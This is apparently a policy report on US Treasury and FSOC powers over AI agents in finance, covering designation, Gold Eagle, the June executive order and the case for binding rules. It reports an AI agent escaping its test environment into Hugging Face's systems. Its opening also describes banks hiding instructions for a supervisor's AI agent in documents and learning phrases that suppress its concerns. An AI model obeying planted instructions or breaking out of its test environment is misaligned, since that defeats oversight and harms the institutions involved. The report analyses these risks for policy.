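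Banks write many of the documents that a supervisor's agent would read, and a bank could hide an instruction to the agent in one of them. Banks might also learn which phrases make the agent less likely to raise concerns. The agent would need access to confidential information about many banks, so a hijacker could steal far more from it than from any single bank's agent. If it ran on the same model as the agents it supervised, it might also miss the same errors they do.

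These risks are manageable if the agent can only read and recommend. A false alarm then takes up a few hours of an examiner's time, while an agent that could restrict a bank's payments by itself might start a run. The supervisor would also have to pay for the model, secure computers and staff to check the agent's work. It would probably buy the model from one of the few companies that it might one day want to designate as critical, and would then depend on a company it was supposed to oversee.

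## What powers does the US Treasury have, and how has it used them?

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), which the Treasury Secretary chairs, is responsible for looking for risks across the US financial system. The current Secretary, Scott Bessent, calls himself "one of the point people on our AI policy", Mueller reports. But the Secretary cannot simply order a bank or a broker to change how it uses AI agents. The Treasury's powers mostly let it collect information, make recommendations or cut criminals off from money. Regulators that the Secretary does not control write most of the rules for banks and markets.

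### What the law allows

Congress created FSOC in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis. It has ten voting members, most of whom run a financial regulator. Its strongest power is designation, which places a nonbank financial company, such as an insurer or a hedge fund, under the Federal Reserve's supervision and stricter standards. According to the Federal Register (2026), designation requires a two-thirds vote that includes the Secretary's. FSOC must also find that the company's distress or its activities could threaten US financial stability.

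FSOC can also designate payment and clearing systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* lists eight such systems designated since 2012. It also lists four designated companies, all of which FSOC had released from designation by 2018.

FSOC can also recommend that another regulator adopt stricter rules. Under section 120 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the regulator must adopt them or explain in writing within 90 days why it will not. Although the regulator can refuse, the pressure may still lead it to act. In 2012, after SEC commissioners failed to agree on reforms for money market funds, FSOC proposed a formal recommendation. FSOC never finalized it, and the SEC adopted its own reforms in 2014.

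The Office of Financial Research, part of the Treasury, collects data for the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC). It can subpoena financial companies and set standard formats for the data that firms report, so it would be well suited to keeping a register of AI agents. But it may lack the leadership for a big new project. FSOC minutes (Financial Stability Oversight Council, 2025) show that in December 2025 the office had only an official "performing the duties of the Director".

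Two other parts of the Treasury deal with illegal money. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) enforces the Bank Secrecy Act, under which banks, crypto exchanges and other money businesses must check their customers and report suspicious payments. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) imposes sanctions, which freeze a target's property and ban Americans from dealing with the target. Most sanctions programmes are based on a 1977 law that the president can use only after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad.

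The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a Treasury bureau, has the most direct power over agents at national banks. By law, the Comptroller works under the Treasury Secretary's "general direction", but the Secretary may not delay or block an OCC rule or intervene in a case before the agency. Secretary Bessent can urge the OCC to examine agents more closely, but cannot tell it to penalise a particular bank. The OCC's independence is weaker in practice than in law because the president can remove the Comptroller.

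### A higher bar for designation

In March 2026, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) voted unanimously to propose new guidance on when it would designate a nonbank financial company. The proposal would largely restore its 2019 approach, according to a law firm's account on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026). It would replace FSOC's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023), which had made designation easier. FSOC took comments until 14 May and took up designations again in July, but it does not appear to have issued a final version by early December, so the 2023 guidance is probably still in force.

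| | Approach since 2023 | March 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Where FSOC starts | It can consider a company directly | It looks at activities across the market first |
| What counts as a threat | Events that could "substantially impair" the system's support for the economy | Damage to finance bad enough to severely harm the wider economy |
| Costs and benefits | No required comparison | Benefits must justify the costs |
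| Chance that the company gets into trouble | Not assessed | Assessed before any designation |

The last two requirements follow a 2016 ruling in which a federal judge struck down FSOC's designation of the insurer MetLife, partly because FSOC had not weighed the costs. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* reports that business groups had asked for the 2023 guidance to be withdrawn. FSOC has not designated a company for more than a decade, so the bar for designation was already high in practice.

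FSOC now proposes to drop "destabilizing activities" from its list of weaknesses to look for, a smaller change that matters more for AI agents. In the 2023 framework, this category covered legal trading practices that make markets much more volatile. A hundred agents that all sell at once would fit that description well. FSOC says the category was poorly defined and circular. It would still look at related weaknesses, such as borrowing and links between firms, but herding would no longer have an obvious place on the list.

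FSOC would also start to consider whether regulation holds back economic growth, and treat regulation that does as a possible risk to financial stability. Anyone proposing a strict rule for AI agents might then have to show that the rule would not itself threaten stability.

### An AI lab whose model most banks use

If most large US banks ran their agents on one lab's model, a bad update could disrupt them all on the same day. FSOC exists to identify this kind of dependence, but it can designate only a company that is "predominantly engaged in financial activities". Under the Dodd-Frank Act, this means that at least 85% of the company's revenue or assets must come from or relate to such activities.

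If the lab earns $50 billion a year, $6 billion of it from banks, insurers and funds, then at most 12% of its revenue could count as financial. Some or all of that $6 billion might count because US banking rules treat processing financial data as a financial activity. For the share to reach 85% while the lab's other revenue stayed at $44 billion, its financial revenue would have to grow to about $249 billion, more than 40 times the $6 billion. The asset test is no easier to meet, because a lab's money goes largely into chips and data centres.

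The test depends on a company's main business, not on how much the financial system relies on it. A lab could supply every bank in the country and still not meet it. But if a lab put a payments or lending business into a separate subsidiary, FSOC could designate that subsidiary. In 2013 it designated GE Capital, General Electric's finance arm, but not the parent company, which also made jet engines. Designating a lab's subsidiary would not give the Fed control over the model that banks rent from the parent.

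The closest power is probably in the Bank Service Company Act, which lets bank regulators examine a supplier's work as if the bank were doing it itself. Congress wrote the Act with bookkeeping and cheque sorting in mind, and an AI lab could argue that supplying a general-purpose model is a different kind of service. That argument would be weaker if the lab ran the bank's payment agent than if it only sold access to a model. A similar power covers suppliers whose services are integral to a designated payment or clearing system.

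The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) could recommend that bank regulators require a tested substitute for any AI agent that does an essential job. This would put the duty on the banks, not on the AI lab. The Office of Financial Research could ask the banks which models they use, but it could not subpoena the lab, because its subpoenas reach only financial companies. The Secretary does not personally hold either power.

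### A trading firm run by agents

A trading firm easily passes the 85% test, but it may be too small to designate. If a firm's agents lost all $2 billion of its own money in an hour, FSOC would have to show that this could threaten US financial stability. Knight Capital's loss of more than $460 million in 2012 did not threaten it. A firm that had borrowed $100 billion from large banks would be a better candidate, but the main reason to designate it would then be its debt, regardless of whether people or agents chose the trades.

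Designation also fits herding badly, because the firms whose agents sell together may each be too small to designate. The activities-based approach in the March proposal makes more sense here. FSOC would write to the SEC or the CFTC, describe the risk and ask for a written reply by a set date. It might, for example, recommend a way to combine the separate limits an agent faces at different brokers, though the SEC could reject the recommendation.

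The Treasury has one relevant power that doesn't require a vote in FSOC. Under the Government Securities Act of 1986 and later amendments, it writes some of the rules for dealers in US government bonds and can require anyone with a very large position in a particular bond to report it. These reports could reveal that one firm's agents had bought much of a bond issue, but not that agents at fifty firms had each bought a modest amount for the same reason.

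If the firm was already collapsing and an ordinary bankruptcy would endanger the financial system, the Secretary could have the FDIC take it over. The Secretary would first need a recommendation from the Fed and either the SEC or the FDIC, and would have to consult the president. No Secretary has used this power since Congress created it in 2010. A takeover might protect the firm's lenders, but it would come too late to stop the agents.

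### A crypto agent with no known owner

FSOC has nothing to designate if no company owns or runs an agent. FinCEN has a similar problem because its rules apply to businesses and people. It can fine an exchange that ignores suspicious payments, but if it fined the agent itself, no business or person would pay the fine.

Sanctions look more promising, because OFAC has listed individual wallet addresses since 2018. If investigators traced the agent to a North Korean group, OFAC could list the agent's addresses immediately. If the owner is unknown, OFAC has to show that a foreign country or person has an interest in the property, and it may have no evidence either way.

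This can fail, as it did with Tornado Cash, a crypto-mixing service that OFAC sanctioned in 2022 along with the smart contracts that ran it. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that OFAC could not block contracts that nobody could change or control under the 1977 law, because they were not anyone's property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The creator of an AI agent who had given up all control of it might rely on the same reasoning. The tokens in the agent's wallet are easier to treat as property than code is, but it would still be unclear whose property they are.

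The 2001 Patriot Act also lets FinCEN declare a whole class of transactions with a foreign connection to be a money-laundering concern and make US firms record or report them. FinCEN does not have to name an owner to do this. In 2023 it proposed using this power on crypto mixing. It could in principle do the same for payments from unregistered agents, but exchanges would first need a way to recognise those payments.

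The GENIUS Act, which Congress passed in 2025 to regulate stablecoins, may help more. It requires issuers to be able to freeze tokens when they receive a lawful order, which must identify the tokens or accounts but does not appear to need an owner's name. The Act takes effect by 18 January 2027. The government can also file a forfeiture case against money itself, even if nobody knows who owns it. The Justice Department brings those cases, and the Treasury would mostly trace the payments.

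| Case | Could FSOC designate it? | Closest power | Who would use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI lab | Probably not, because too little of its business is financial | Examining it as a supplier to banks | OCC, Fed and FDIC |
| Trading firm run by agents | Only if it is very large or heavily indebted | Stricter trading rules, on FSOC's recommendation | SEC or CFTC |
| Crypto agent with no known owner | No | Sanctions if there is a foreign link, otherwise an order to freeze its stablecoins | OFAC, or a court |

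### From a working group to an urgent meeting

By December 2025, an AI working group was one of FSOC's four areas of work, according to the council's minutes. The 22 House members who had asked for such a group a month earlier were mainly worried about the valuations of AI companies. FSOC gave the group a wider remit, which included financial firms' use of AI.

In early 2026 the Treasury published an AI risk framework and a lexicon for financial firms. Both are voluntary. Shared definitions matter because if a bank and its supplier mean different things by "human oversight", each may think the other is providing it.

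On 23 March the Treasury and FSOC announced the AI Innovation Series, a set of meetings between officials and companies. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026), they had held four roundtables by 15 July. Treasury staff briefed the council that day on the roundtables and the working group's progress. In June the Investment Company Institute, which represents the fund industry, commended the council for looking at AI's effect on financial stability and economic security, in *Considerations for FSOC on Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (2026).

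By then, much of the agenda had shifted to cyberattacks. On 7 April, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large banks to the Treasury at short notice to discuss Anthropic's Mythos model. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that they wanted to make sure the banks knew what such models could do and were protecting their systems. Those called included the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not attend.

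Regulators consider every bank at the meeting important to the whole financial system. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that officials saw a systemic risk and were not just continuing the administration's separate quarrel with Anthropic. But the worry was about outsiders using AI to break into banks, not about what the banks' own agents might do.

### The June executive order

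Mueller reports that Bessent spent the following months steering the administration away from a hands-off approach and helped shape the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) gives the Treasury two main tasks.

The Treasury helps design a voluntary review of powerful models with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. The NSA's director uses classified tests to decide whether a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and the two jointly choose which partners get early access. A bank with early access might use the model to search its own software for flaws.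 The order rules out any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

These tests measure hacking ability. They would not show whether a model tends to join a bank run, or to agree to a circular trade when it cannot meet a revenue target, so a model that is harmless by the NSA's standard could still be a poor choice for a trading agent.

The Treasury's other task was to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, already does similar work, so the Treasury may seem an odd choice. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told a House committee that people who misuse AI are mostly after money, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026).

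At a hearing the day after Trump signed the order, Senator Mark Warner told Bessent that a purely voluntary system would put banks and national security at risk, and that an earlier draft had been stronger. Bessent replied that the only change was to the deadline for the clearinghouse, which went from 90 days to 30.

### What the clearinghouse has done

The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle. Suppose a bank's AI finds a flaw in payment software that 200 other banks also use. Without coordination, several banks might spend weeks finding the same flaw, and the software company might get a dozen reports that describe it differently. Gold Eagle is supposed to confirm that the flaw is real, judge how urgent it is and help get the repair to everybody who needs it.

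SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes Gold Eagle as a way to coordinate, without the power to direct companies to fix flaws. The bank in the earlier example would still install only 40 fixes a week. If Gold Eagle ranks the flaws well, those 40 will address the most dangerous ones, which could make the bank much safer. If it sends the bank another 30 reports a week with no clear ranking, the bank may be worse off.

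The administration said in July that Gold Eagle had begun to take in and rank flaws, but gave no figures. In August, CISA and the Treasury launched software to screen and sort reports of flaws, according to Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Experts interviewed by Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, thought the government's promises were overblown, but expected some help with deciding what to fix first. There appears to be no public count of the flaws Gold Eagle has found or helped to fix, so it is hard to say whether the government or the experts were right.

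It is also not entirely clear whether the Treasury runs Gold Eagle. SC Media noted at the launch that the administration had not named an agency to oversee daily operations. By September, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, described the Treasury, CISA and others as managing it jointly.

Banks also have a legal reason to hesitate before reporting an unfixed flaw, because the report is evidence that they knew about it. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) cites a cybersecurity lawyer who warned that such reports could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. The 2015 law on sharing information about threats gives companies some protection, but *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (K&L Gates, 2026) noted in July that the law's core protections would expire on 30 September unless Congress extended them. A small bank without a large legal department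 might reasonably decide to fix a flaw without reporting it.

*Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reports that an intruder got into part of the systems of FinCEN, a Treasury bureau, in late November, and that the bureau took some of them offline. There is no suggestion that the intruder reached Gold Eagle. But a list of unrepaired flaws in bank software would be among the most valuable things a hacker could steal from the government, and banks will want to know who is guarding it. Comptroller Jonathan Gould told a House committee on 1 December that the OCC draws on the Treasury's cybersecurity resources.

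### What the senators asked for

Warner's June letter asked the Treasury, among other things, to bring banks, technology companies and consumers together, work out how agents are being used, and develop rules for them. The letter also asked what the Treasury had learned from the AI Innovation Series and whether it had access to the most powerful models for its own tests. At the hearing, Warner asked Bessent whether agents needed strong fiduciary rules. Bessent did not address the question, saying instead that the order struck a good balance between innovation and safety and that other industries could learn from the banks' cybersecurity.

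In August, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Bessent to recommend oversight of AI models before their release. No written reply to either senator appears to be public. Members of both parties pressed Bessent on AI again at a House hearing on 15 September (Williams, 2026, *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing*).

FSOC seems to have turned its attention away from AI for a time. A Treasury release about its 29 September meeting, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), mentions household finances, fraud, and simpler bank rules. It includes technology in a general review of the quarter but lists no item from the AI working group. The council also approved a budget of $9.3 million for the year. The database of US share and option orders costs about 27 times as much to run, so FSOC could not build a similar database for AI agents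 without other funding.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the talks with China

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026) lists its four leaders as the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a senior technology official at the Department of War and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to the president and the White House chief of staff.

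None of the four comes from the Treasury, although the task force will deal with operators of critical infrastructure, which include banks. Its head, Jay Clayton, knows financial markets, having chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020. None of the four comes from CISA either (Geller 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). The two agencies that launched Gold Eagle's software in August are therefore not represented in the leadership of the body that is supposed to coordinate such work. Treasury officials may still contribute at a lower level.

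Bessent has a clearer role in talks with China. In September, he and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York, including the risk of rogue agents and the use of AI by terrorists or other groups for cyber or biological attacks. *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reports that the US plans to propose a system for warning China about serious AI incidents, so that both governments can act before a problem spreads.

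Such a warning could be very useful in finance. Suppose a Chinese model that anyone can download starts to misread a common type of bond price after an update, and trading agents in Shanghai are the first to react. If US regulators heard about it within an hour, they could ask American firms whether they use the same version before markets open in New York. The two governments would have to agree on what counts as serious, and each would worry about revealing a weakness that the other could exploit. Whoever receives the warning must also be able to find the affected firms, and the US has no register of agents to search.

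The plan may not get that far, because Trump said in late September that he did not want an AI safety deal with China, though a narrow warning system might not count as one. Bessent puts most of the responsibility on developers. He said, "Well, then they should slow down," when asked about AI executives who call for regulation.

### Which measures concern agents

Much of what the Treasury did in 2026 addressed hackers' use of AI, which only partly helps against uncontrolled agents. Fixing software flaws makes it harder for an outsider to break into a bank and take over its agent, but prompt injection can work on software that has no flaw in the usual sense. Fixing flaws also would not help with an agent that malfunctions, pursues the wrong goal or has no owner.

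| Measure | Main concern | Does it deal with agents? |
|---|---|---|
| FSOC working group, AI Innovation Series, risk framework and lexicon | AI in finance generally | Only as one use of AI among many |
| April meeting with bank heads | Cyberattacks | No |
| Voluntary review of models | Cyberattacks | No |
| Gold Eagle | Cyberattacks | No |
| OCC framework for examiners | Banks' own use of AI | Yes |
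| Talks with China and proposed warning system | Serious AI incidents | Yes, in the talks |

None of these measures puts a new legal duty on financial firms. The June order mentions AI agents once, where it directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That covers a thief who uses an agent to steal data but not a bank whose agent does damage by accident. The Commerce Department took the strictest federal action against any AI model in this period, imposing the export controls that took Mythos offline in June.

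A bipartisan Senate bill introduced on 6 August would give FSOC more specific duties on AI in the financial sector by amending the law that created the council. PolicySoup's *S. 5358 (119th)* (2026) shows the bill still with the Senate Banking Committee. It will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

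## Should the Treasury lead, and should the rules be binding?

Whether the Treasury should lead and whether the rules should be binding are separate questions. The Treasury could lead the government's work on AI agents while every safeguard stayed voluntary, or Congress could pass strict rules and have another agency enforce them. The choice of leader depends mainly on which agency has the knowledge and legal power, while the case for binding rules depends on whether firms would protect other people without being forced to.

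### The case for the Treasury

Problems with AI agents can spread from banks to markets to payment systems, but most regulators oversee only one of these. The Treasury Secretary chairs the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), where the regulators meet, can bring together the heads of banks and AI labs, and oversees sanctions against attackers abroad. No other official can do all three, but each part of this argument for Treasury leadership has limits.

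Suppose agents are moving savings out of several banks and into money market funds. Bank regulators can see the deposits leaving and the SEC can see the funds growing, but neither sees the whole movement. The Secretary can call an FSOC meeting and have them compare figures, but cannot tell the SEC or the Federal Reserve how to respond.

FSOC's attention also depends heavily on its chair. *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in October Bessent dismissed the possibility of "systemic" economic risks from the AI boom. He was talking about investment rather than agents, but a chair who took the same view of agents could give them little time. A majority of members can also call a meeting, however.

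The Secretary can convene people. Bessent got the heads of large banks to Washington at short notice in April, and said on 20 September that the US had proposed to China a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). Two weeks later, Stan described that proposal as still planned. The AI labs, however, have gone to the White House for their main meetings, including one in August on a voluntary framework for reviewing models and another in September. The Secretary also cannot make a bank install a payment cap just by calling a meeting.

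Sanctions help against foreign hackers who take over an agent, but not when an American bank's agent malfunctions or a hundred funds' agents all sell at once. They justify a Treasury role in pursuing attackers, which is much narrower than leading policy on AI agents in general.

### Staff, growth and agents outside finance

The Treasury writes few market rules, so it would have to persuade other regulators to act. It also has limited technical staff. The June executive order relies on the National Security Agency to test models' hacking ability, and the Office of Financial Research would need many more specialists to run simulations of trading agents.

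The government as a whole has lost expertise. Senator Warren wrote that the administration had fired "countless technologists" and cut the cybersecurity agency CISA's workforce by almost a third in 2025 (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Presses Secretary Bessent on Cybersecurity Resilience of Financial Sector*, 2026). The June order required the federal personnel office to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists within 60 days (White House), but these specialists do not necessarily understand how bank runs start.

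The Treasury also promotes economic growth. Mueller reports that Bessent described the task in June as balancing innovation and safety so that the US keeps its lead over China. The Treasury may therefore reject a safeguard that slows banks' use of AI, even one that would make a crisis less likely.

This objection applies to other regulators too. The SEC must consider efficiency, competition and capital formation when it writes many of its rules. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) told Parliament that the Bank of England was "proactively promoting" the responsible adoption of new technology. A regulator that cared only about safety might ban useful agents, so the better protection is to require the lead agency to publish its reasons for rejecting a safeguard.

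The Treasury's lack of authority outside finance is harder to fix. If an agent runs on hijacked televisions and sends small businesses false invoices, the Treasury may help trace the money, but it cannot make manufacturers repair the televisions or make an AI lab change a model. The Treasury could therefore lead on agents in finance, but it would need other departments to deal with problems outside finance.

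### Who else could lead?

The SEC and the CFTC can write binding rules and fine firms that break them, but they do not always use this power. In July 2023, the SEC proposed requiring brokers and investment advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest when their use of predictive software, including AI, put the firm's interests ahead of the client's. For investment services, this came close to Senator Warner's duty of loyalty. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025 under new leadership.

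The bank regulators have examiners who can inspect an agent before it fails. But they left agents out of their joint guidance in April, and only the OCC has since published a framework that covers them.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), works with AI labs to test their models. It could find out whether a model tends to join a bank run, but it cannot make a bank stop using the model. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says the government can build on the labs' partnership with CAISI. It also argues that the government has things no company can replicate, such as classified intelligence and secure computers for testing. These would help guard against hacking more than herding, because the important information about herding is in banks' and brokers' records.

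A proposal from Dartmouth's Rockefeller Center (2026) would create a US Agency for Artificial Intelligence to regulate how organisations use AI, not how labs develop it. Low-risk systems would have to meet transparency requirements, and riskier ones would need audits and human oversight. The riskiest would need approval from a board of experts from different fields before use.

A new agency could oversee the same AI agent in a bank, a shop or a hospital, which no financial regulator can do. But a bank would then answer to two regulators for the same agent, and they might disagree. Building the agency would also take time. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010, even though it took over staff and rules from existing agencies. The current administration is unlikely to support such a body, since it has proposed a framework to promote innovation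 without new regulators, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*.

The Super Intelligence Force reports to the president, so it can settle disputes between departments that the Treasury cannot. Its charter requires it to plan for threats from AI while "preventing overregulation and regulatory capture", according to Riley (2026) in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*. Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control over its regulator. The force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities by about the start of February 2027, and will then recommend how agencies can respond better under their existing powers.

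None of the force's four leaders comes from the Treasury, but Riley cites a Wall Street Journal report that Bessent will be a member. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds that the force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and AI companies, among others.

| Possible leader | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
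| Treasury, through FSOC | Brings all the financial regulators together | Cannot order them to act |
| SEC and CFTC | Can write and enforce market rules | Each covers only part of the system |
| Bank regulators | Can inspect agents inside banks | Little power over funds and crypto |
| CAISI at NIST | Can test models | Cannot give orders to banks or labs |
| New AI agency | Could cover agents in every industry | Needs a new law, money and staff |
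| Super Intelligence Force | Has the president's backing | Cannot write rules itself |

The Treasury has the best claim to coordinate work on AI agents in finance. It could use FSOC to get regulators to agree on which of them collects data on agents and which one acts if many agents start selling at the same time. The SEC, the CFTC and the bank regulators would still write and enforce the rules, and CAISI could test the models. This arrangement would need no new agency, but it would depend on the Secretary giving agents more attention than FSOC has so far.

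### What the companies promised in September

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including reviews by outside evaluators and independent board-level oversight (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended. They also said they would work to stop their AI from hacking into other systems (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

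Trump called the accord "morally binding". Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that it creates no legally binding rules, so a company that skips an audit breaks only a promise. That promise might still have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission has long treated broken public promises about privacy as deception and could try the same approach if a company misled its customers about audits.

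The accord does little about agents in finance. The companies that signed it make AI models and chips, and none is primarily a bank, an exchange or a payment network. An audit could catch a model that breaks into other computers, but it could not catch the risk that the agents of 80 funds, each working as intended, crash the market together.

The accord's supporters also disagree about what comes next. The accord mentions future "laws or regulations" without describing any. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

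### Where politicians, regulators and companies stand

Bessent wants AI labs to manage the risks themselves, but he said in a September interview that the government would not give them a liability shield, meaning legal protection from claims for harm. He blamed OpenAI's management for an incident in which the company's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) quotes him as saying of the labs, "They can slow down any time they want to."

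Refusing labs a liability shield keeps binding law in place, since a court can still order a lab to pay damages. The threat of damages gives a lab a reason to prevent its agent from breaking into a company. That threat works less well if agents at 80 funds cause a crash together, because each fund can blame the others and no victim can trace a loss to one agent. Damages also come too late to save a bank that has failed.

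Trump went further in a September social media post, writing that the US already had "tremendous" regulatory and criminal power over AI companies and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. A president can act quickly in an emergency, but a bank cannot design its controls around decisions the president has not yet made.

In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Warren objects that the June order makes the review of powerful models "entirely optional" and argues that companies could ignore it whenever it became inconvenient. She wants stronger rules on bank supervision, software repairs, outside suppliers and the sharing of information about threats. These rules would help against hackers and unreliable suppliers, but would do little about agents that sell together.

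Warren's letter gives a White House pledge on electricity as an example of a failed voluntary promise. In March 2026, AI companies promised not to pass the higher power costs from their data centres on to consumers, and Warren says bills have soared anyway. But the reports the letter cites on rising bills date from September 2025 and February 2026, before the pledge, so they do not show that the companies broke it.

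Senator Warner wants clear rules for agents, including the duty of loyalty. At a hearing on 2 September, members of Congress considered who is responsible when agents move money, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026). State attorneys general want Congress to do more about AI in the financial system, Pape reports. The White House framework would instead have federal law override state AI laws. If Congress did that without setting federal requirements for agents, it would remove some protections.

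Breeden has not called for a particular law. In the June speech, she asked whether "technology-agnostic" rules, which treat AI like any other tool, are still enough, since they were not written with autonomous agents in mind. She thinks more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability may be needed. Burges Salmon quotes another regulator's view that legislation "will never keep up", though that regulator also says some areas will still need detailed rules.

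The financial industry generally prefers guidance to new rules. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports that British firms told regulators existing rules did not prevent safe use of AI, but asked for practical guidance and closer scrutiny of outside models and data. The firms were responding to a 2022 paper, before agents became common. In 2026 GFMA, which represents large financial firms, asked the FSB not to turn its recommendations into prescriptive rules. Yet Bank of America is limiting outside agents until it is clear who is liable, so banks may welcome binding rules that settle liability.

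Some academics want stricter controls. The law professor Hilary Allen argued in *Driverless Finance* (2020) that regulators should take a precautionary approach to sophisticated financial algorithms, because a financial collapse could do enormous harm to society. A precautionary regulator would restrict a risky agent before there was proof it could cause a crisis. But people can imagine almost any agent causing a crisis, so this approach could also restrict agents that would have made the system safer.

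Some AI labs also favour a stronger government role. Amodei has called for government support to make safety standards legally binding, and OpenAI's blueprint proposes a federal framework with tests and outside audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint's main requirements depend on unstated prerequisites. For example, an auditor needs an agreed standard to judge whether a trading agent is safe. If a law required audits without one, auditors might certify agents against different standards.

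### Rules that go out of date or drive business abroad

Regulation AT, which the CFTC proposed in 2015, shows how a detailed rule can age. It would have required firms that used automated trading to limit their orders, test their software and have a kill switch. Firms would also have had to store their source code where the CFTC and the Justice Department could inspect it without a subpoena. Traders feared that their strategies would leak. In 2016 the CFTC revised the plan so that the commission itself would have to approve any request for code. The opposition continued, and the CFTC withdrew the whole proposal in 2020.

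The source code requirement would be much less useful for today's AI agents. An agent's behaviour depends largely on a model that another company trained, so an investigator who read the trading firm's own code might learn little about why the agent sold. But the order limits and kill switches would still work, since they do not depend on how the software makes decisions.

The principles that the CFTC adopted in December 2020, in place of the withdrawn proposal, are also binding, so the withdrawal was not a clear victory for opponents of binding rules. The principles require futures exchanges to have rules that prevent and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, and to check electronic orders before they are executed. The CFTC dropped detailed requirements for trading firms but kept a legal duty on exchanges. Requiring banks to cap payments, while letting each bank choose the amount,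 would similarly impose a legal duty without prescribing the details.

Rules can also move business to other countries. Under Regulation Q, the Federal Reserve capped the interest that US banks could pay on deposits. When market rates rose above the cap in the 1960s, large depositors moved dollars to London, where the cap did not apply, and American banks opened branches there to keep the business. The rule helped to build a large dollar market that US regulators found harder to supervise.

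Agents could move abroad even more easily, but only if their work can move with them. A crypto trader who dislikes an American rule can use a foreign exchange. A bank that pays American suppliers from American accounts cannot escape a payment cap by running its agent in Singapore, because the cap applies to the account. Rules are harder to avoid if they apply to the bank, broker or exchange that an agent has to use, wherever the agent runs.

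Bessent's main concern is losing the lead to China. Stan quotes his warning that Chinese models can be "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones but have no guardrails. If so, strict rules for American labs might lead some banks to switch to less safe Chinese models. That is a reason to regulate the banks instead, because a payment cap works on an agent whichever country its model comes from.

### Promises that become expensive to keep

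Suppose a safety check costs a payment company $5 million a year and prevents $12 million of losses, of which $4 million would fall on the company and $8 million on other people. Society gains $7 million from the check, but the company loses $1 million. The company may also lose customers to a rival that skips the check and processes payments faster. Even if the company sincerely promised to use the check, it could still drop it after a bad year.

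If the company would bear $10 million of the losses, it would gain $5 million from the check and might need no rule. Voluntary promises are therefore more reliable when a failure mostly hurts the firm that made the promise, as when a faulty trading agent loses only its owner's money. They are less reliable for herding and bank runs, where most of the losses fall on others. Making firms liable can shift some of these losses back to them, but only if a court can work out who caused which losses.

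The SEC tried voluntary supervision before the 2008 financial crisis. It had no power to require large investment banks to accept supervision of their whole group, so from 2004 it let them opt in. The five largest independent banks all joined. By late September 2008, Bear Stearns had been rescued through a sale, Lehman Brothers was bankrupt and Merrill Lynch had agreed to be bought. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme and said it was "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work".

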